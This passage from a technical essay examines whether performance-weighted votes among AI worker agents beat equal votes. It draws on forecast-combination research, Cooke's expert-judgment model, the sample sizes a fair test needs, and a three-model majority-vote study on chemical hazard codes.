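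Economists have the same problem with numerical forecasts. In 1969, Bates and Granger derived the weights that minimize the expected squared error of a combined forecast. In practice, a simple average often does as well or better, which Stock and Watson named the *forecast combination puzzle* in 2004. *Corrected Forecast Combinations* (2026) still says the optimal weights perform poorly in real applications. *Forecast combinations* (Wang, Hyndman and colleagues, 2022) reviews more than 50 years of research and concludes that simple combinations are hard to beat. In the M4 forecasting competition, for example, an equal-weight combination came third on yearly data.

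The best-studied explanation for why weighting can fail to beat equal weights is estimation error. Suppose two forecasts have independent errors with variances of 1 and 1.5. The best weights, 0.6 and 0.4, give the combined forecast an error variance of 0.600, only 4% below the 0.625 from equal weights. Missing the best weight by 0.1 in either direction cancels that gain, and weights estimated from fewer than about 24 past forecasts typically miss by more than 0.1.

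Smith and Wallis analyzed the extreme case in 2009. If the best weights happen to be equal, estimating them can only add error. Qian, Rolling and colleagues (2015), in *On the Forecast Combination Puzzle*, list several other explanations:

- The largest possible gain is often small, as Elliott found.
- Conditions change, so weights fitted to old data no longer suit new data.
- Analysts usually discard poor forecasts before combining the rest, so the remaining ones deserve similar weights.
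- Researchers say little about the simple average when it does badly.

Because of the last two, published results may make equal weights look better than they would be for a team of unscreened workers.

Qian and colleagues also distinguish between trying to match the best forecaster and trying to beat it by combining forecasts. With *K* forecasters and *T* past outcomes, trying to match the best one adds an unavoidable estimation error roughly proportional to log(*K*)/*T*. Trying to find the best combination adds an error roughly proportional to *K* log(1 + *T*/*K*)/*T*, if *T* is larger than *K*². With five forecasters and 100 outcomes, the second expression is about nine times the first, although the constants in front of them may differ. If an orchestrator has one clearly superior worker, it should therefore try to identify that worker rather than fit a full set of weights. Qian and colleagues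 also recommend including the simple average as a candidate, so that the method can fall back on it.

Some apparent ties between weighted and equal combinations may come from weak tests. *Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (Frazier, Covey and colleagues, 2023) simulated a case where the best weights were 25% and 75%. With fewer than 1,000 observations, a standard test detected the advantage over equal weights less than half the time. Both combinations use the same forecasts, and noise in those forecasts can easily hide the effect of the weights. So a test that finds no significant difference is weak evidence that the weights don't matter.

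Frazier and colleagues show that fitting the forecasting models and the weights in one step avoids the problem, but an orchestrator that uses finished models can't do this. Even training directly on the combined forecast may gain little. The neural forecaster in *The Simulacrum* (2026) learns the combination directly, but it beat a simple average of two component forecasts in only about 49 to 59% of cases, depending on the dataset.

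Results can also differ within a single project. In *Chimeric forecasting* (2022), weighting by past performance improved a combination of computer models that predicted US deaths from COVID-19. With one way of handling missing forecasts, weighting didn't improve combinations that included human forecasters, and it made little difference to predictions of case numbers.

Small errors in the weights affect votes less than averages, because many sets of weights produce the same winning answer. In *Towards Group Learning* (2022), votes weighted by imperfect judgments of each expert's competence were less accurate than the optimal log-odds vote but often came close. A larger error can change which agents win a whole class of disagreements, as in the opening example.

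### Experts weighted by their answers to test questions

Research on human experts supports weighting more strongly. In Roger Cooke's *classical model*, experts give numerical estimates for the questions of interest and for test questions whose answers the analyst knows or will soon learn. For each quantity, an expert usually gives three values, which they think the true answer has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below.

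An expert's weight is the product of two scores. *Statistical accuracy* measures how well the true answers fit the expert's stated probabilities. About 5% of the answers should fall below the expert's lowest value, 45% in each of the two middle ranges, and 5% above the highest value. *Informativeness* is higher when the expert's ranges are narrower. Experts below a cut-off for statistical accuracy get no weight, and the analyst chooses the cut-off that gives the combined estimate the best score on the test questions.

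In an early comparison of 45 studies, these weights scored better than equal weights in 44. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) points out two biases in this result. The comparison used the same formula and the same questions to set the weights and to measure their success.

Colson and Cooke (2017) removed the second bias in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*. For each of 33 later studies, they set the weights on 80% of the test questions, scored the result on the other 20%, and averaged over all such splits. Performance weights beat equal weights in 26 studies, down from 32 when they used the same questions for fitting and scoring. In one study, performance weights scored higher than equal weights on the questions used to fit them, but less than half as high on held-out questions.

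*Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) extended the comparison to 49 studies, and performance weights scored higher than equal weights in 42. The paper still used the product of the two measures as the score, so the first bias remains. Average statistical accuracy on held-out questions was 0.43 with performance weights and 0.54 with equal weights, so the advantage of performance weights came from narrower ranges.

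Performance weights also brought the central estimates closer to the truth, but the size of this gain depends on the measure. *Wisdom or Madness* (Cooke, 2025) reports an average error of 2.2 times the true value with performance weights and 3.8 times with equal weights. A few very large errors can dominate such averages. The geometric mean is less sensitive to them, and by that measure the errors with equal weights were only about 13% larger. Both comparisons test the performance weights on the same questions used to fit them, so they probably favor performance weighting.

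Critics also object that test questions can't measure expertise precisely enough. According to one estimate in *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020), ten questions are too few, and detecting a difference of 0.1 in calibration would take 1,546 judgments. Cooke replied in *The Aggregation of Expert Judgment* (2015) that the critics had ignored the public data on how experts perform.

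Those data do show that experts differ in lasting ways. Cooke and colleagues shuffled the answers to each question among the members of a panel, creating imaginary experts who differ only by chance. If the real experts also differed only by chance, their panel's average statistical accuracy should exceed that of 95% of the shuffled panels in two or three of the 49 studies, but it did so in 20.

Measuring each expert's skill is harder. In a study of ice sheets with 20 experts and 16 test questions, the researchers calculated the experts' weights from 13 questions at a time. Eight experts received some weight from at least one set of 13, and for seven of them the weight ranged from 0 to 1 depending on which three questions were left out.

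Choosing a cut-off to maximize the score makes this instability worse. *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (Calleo, 2026) simulated panels of eight experts with 20 test questions. With an optimized cut-off, nearly all the weight went to one or two experts, and the error on new questions ranged from 6% lower to 1% higher than with equal weights. Without a cut-off, the weight spread over three to five experts, and the error was 13 to 19% lower.

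Cooke's experts differ in skill much more than screened economic forecasts differ in accuracy, which probably explains much of the difference between the two literatures. Performance weights helped most in panels where they picked out one very good expert, much as Σ-Mem gained most on the one benchmark with a clearly superior worker. But the gain is hard to predict for a new panel. *Weighting and aggregating expert ecological judgments* (Hemming, Hanea and colleagues, 2020) applied the classical model to forecasts about the Great Barrier Reef and concluded that performance weights can improve judgments but aren't guaranteed to.

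### A fair test

The designer of an orchestrator can test a weighting scheme on the orchestrator's own log as follows.

1. Split the log by date. Set the weights on earlier subtasks and score them on later ones.
2. Compare the weighted vote with an equal vote and with the single worker that did best on the earlier subtasks.
3. Count how often at least one worker was right.
4. Report separately the subtasks on which the weighted and equal votes chose different answers.
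5. Give every method the same computing budget.
6. Calculate the gain with an interval based on paired results, meaning both methods' results on the same subtasks.

The first step applies to every setting that affects the result, including softmax temperatures, cut-offs and the amount of shrinkage. The designer can fit the weights on the oldest part of the log, choose the amount of shrinkage on the next part and test on the newest. The amounts tried should include full shrinkage, which gives every agent an equal vote.

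Related subtasks, such as several changes to the same file, should stay on the same side of the split. They also provide less information than the same number of independent subtasks. In three of the studies that Calleo examined, test questions often covered the same quantity in different regions or years, and 18 to 21 of them provided about as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones.

Leaving out one subtask at a time is a poor substitute for a proper split because it is biased against weighting. Colson and Cooke explain this with two experts who predict coin flips. One always gives heads an 80% chance and the other always gives it 20%. After equal numbers of heads and tails, both have fitted the data equally well and deserve equal weights, which gives tails a 50% chance. If the analyst leaves out one tail, the first expert gets four times the second's weight, and the combined chance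 of tails falls to 32%. The analyst then scores this forecast on the missing tail. Leaving out a head lowers the chance of heads to 32% in the same way, so each forecast is scored on the outcome it makes less likely.

Choosing the best worker by its results on the test subtasks would overstate its accuracy, as probably happened in the AppWorld analysis. An orchestrator that could use one worker should also consider the cost of running several, since even the successful jury of nine small models only narrowly beat its best member. If a weighting scheme asks each worker for a separate confidence estimate, the equal vote should get the same extra compute, perhaps as additional attempts. Weights based on document overlap, which helped Kook and colleagues' search agents, don't require that extra compute.

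If the equal vote is right on 84% of subtasks and at least one worker is right on 86%, no weights can improve accuracy by more than two percentage points. The achievable gain can be far smaller than this limit. In the opening example, at least one of the three workers is right 98.4% of the time, but the best possible vote is right only 84.4% of the time.

Before running the full test, the designer can use the shuffling check from Cooke and colleagues. If shuffling the results among the workers often produces differences between them as large as the real ones, the log gives little reason to use unequal weights. In the opening example, randomly shuffling the 60 results would produce a spread at least as wide as 18, 13 and 13 about one time in seven.

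### How many disagreements a test needs

Only some subtasks help to show whether a weighted vote is better than an equal one. If both votes are right, or both are wrong, the result says nothing about which is better. The gain depends only on the subtasks where exactly one of them is right:

gain = (weighted vote alone right − equal vote alone right) / all subtasks

Suppose that on 10% of subtasks, either the weighted or the unweighted vote is right, but not both. For weighting to raise accuracy by two percentage points, the weighted vote must be the right one on 6% of all subtasks and the unweighted vote on 4%, a 60/40 split of these disagreements. A test needs about 194 disagreements to have an 80% chance of distinguishing that from an even split at the usual 5% significance level, which takes about 1,940 subtasks.

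| Subtasks where exactly one vote is right | Share the weighted vote must win | Disagreements needed | Subtasks needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 70% | 47 | 930 |
| 10% | 60% | 194 | 1,940 |
| 20% | 55% | 783 | 3,910 |

Weights that change many answers for a small net gain are therefore the hardest to test. These figures assume independent subtasks, so a log with many related subtasks would need to be longer.

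Testing the equal vote and the weighted vote on the same subtasks takes much less data than testing them on separate sets. With separate sets, distinguishing 80% accuracy from 82% would take about 6,000 subtasks for each method.

The standard error of the gain is approximately the square root of the number of disagreements, divided by the number of subtasks. Suppose that, out of 2,000 subtasks, only the weighted vote is right on 120 and only the equal vote is right on 80. The gain is two percentage points, the standard error is √200/2,000, or 0.7 points, and the 95% interval runs from 0.6 to 3.4 points. If the counts are 18 and 12 out of 300 subtasks, the gain is still two points, but the interval runs from −1.6 to 5.6. An orchestrator with only 300 logged subtasks should keep equal votes, or shrink its weights strongly towards equality, unless one worker is far more accurate than the others.

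### Three replicas against the best one

*More Agents, More Reliable?* (Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues, 2026) compared a majority vote of three models with each model alone. The models read saved web pages from the European Chemicals Agency and listed the official hazard codes for nine substances. Each model read each page ten times. The vote kept each code that a majority of the models reported. An answer counted as right only if every code matched the official record.

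| Method | Failed runs | Estimated chance of failure |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini alone | 0 of 90 | 0.05–3.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash alone | 7 of 87 | 8.2–12.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B alone | 30 of 90 | 33.9–37.7% |
| Majority vote | 1 of 90 | 1.2–5.0% |

The estimates assume that 80% of future requests concern substances with two or more hazard codes, where all the failures occurred. The vote corrected 36 of the 37 failures by individual models, so it protected well against the weakest model, but it did not clearly do better than GPT-5-mini alone. When Tunctürk and colleagues instead calculated the vote's chance of failure from the three models' separate records, they got 3.6 to 6.2%. This was too pessimistic because it assumed the models failed independently. Under that assumption, Gemini and Qwen should have failed together about three times, but they never did.

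All these ranges are less certain than they look because the number of substances was small. The calculation treats every run as independent, but all of Gemini's failures came from one substance and Qwen's came from three. When the researchers counted each substance once, the ranges for GPT-5-mini and the vote overlapped widely.

The program that combines the answers can also fail. If it failed on 5% of requests, the vote's chance of failure, calculated from the separate records, would rise to between 8.3% and 10.8%, hardly better than Gemini alone. A weighting scheme can fail in more ways than a plain vote. For example, a record may be stale, or a worker's results may be stored under the wrong name. Tunctürk and colleagues therefore advise testing the combining rule like any other component, including what it does when a worker is missing.

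The vote failed only once, when a server error removed Gemini's answer. The rule then required the two remaining models to agree on each code, so a code that Qwen left out was lost. If the votes had been weighted by the models' track records, GPT-5-mini's correct answer would have won. Calling GPT-5-mini alone would have given the same answer with a third of the calls.
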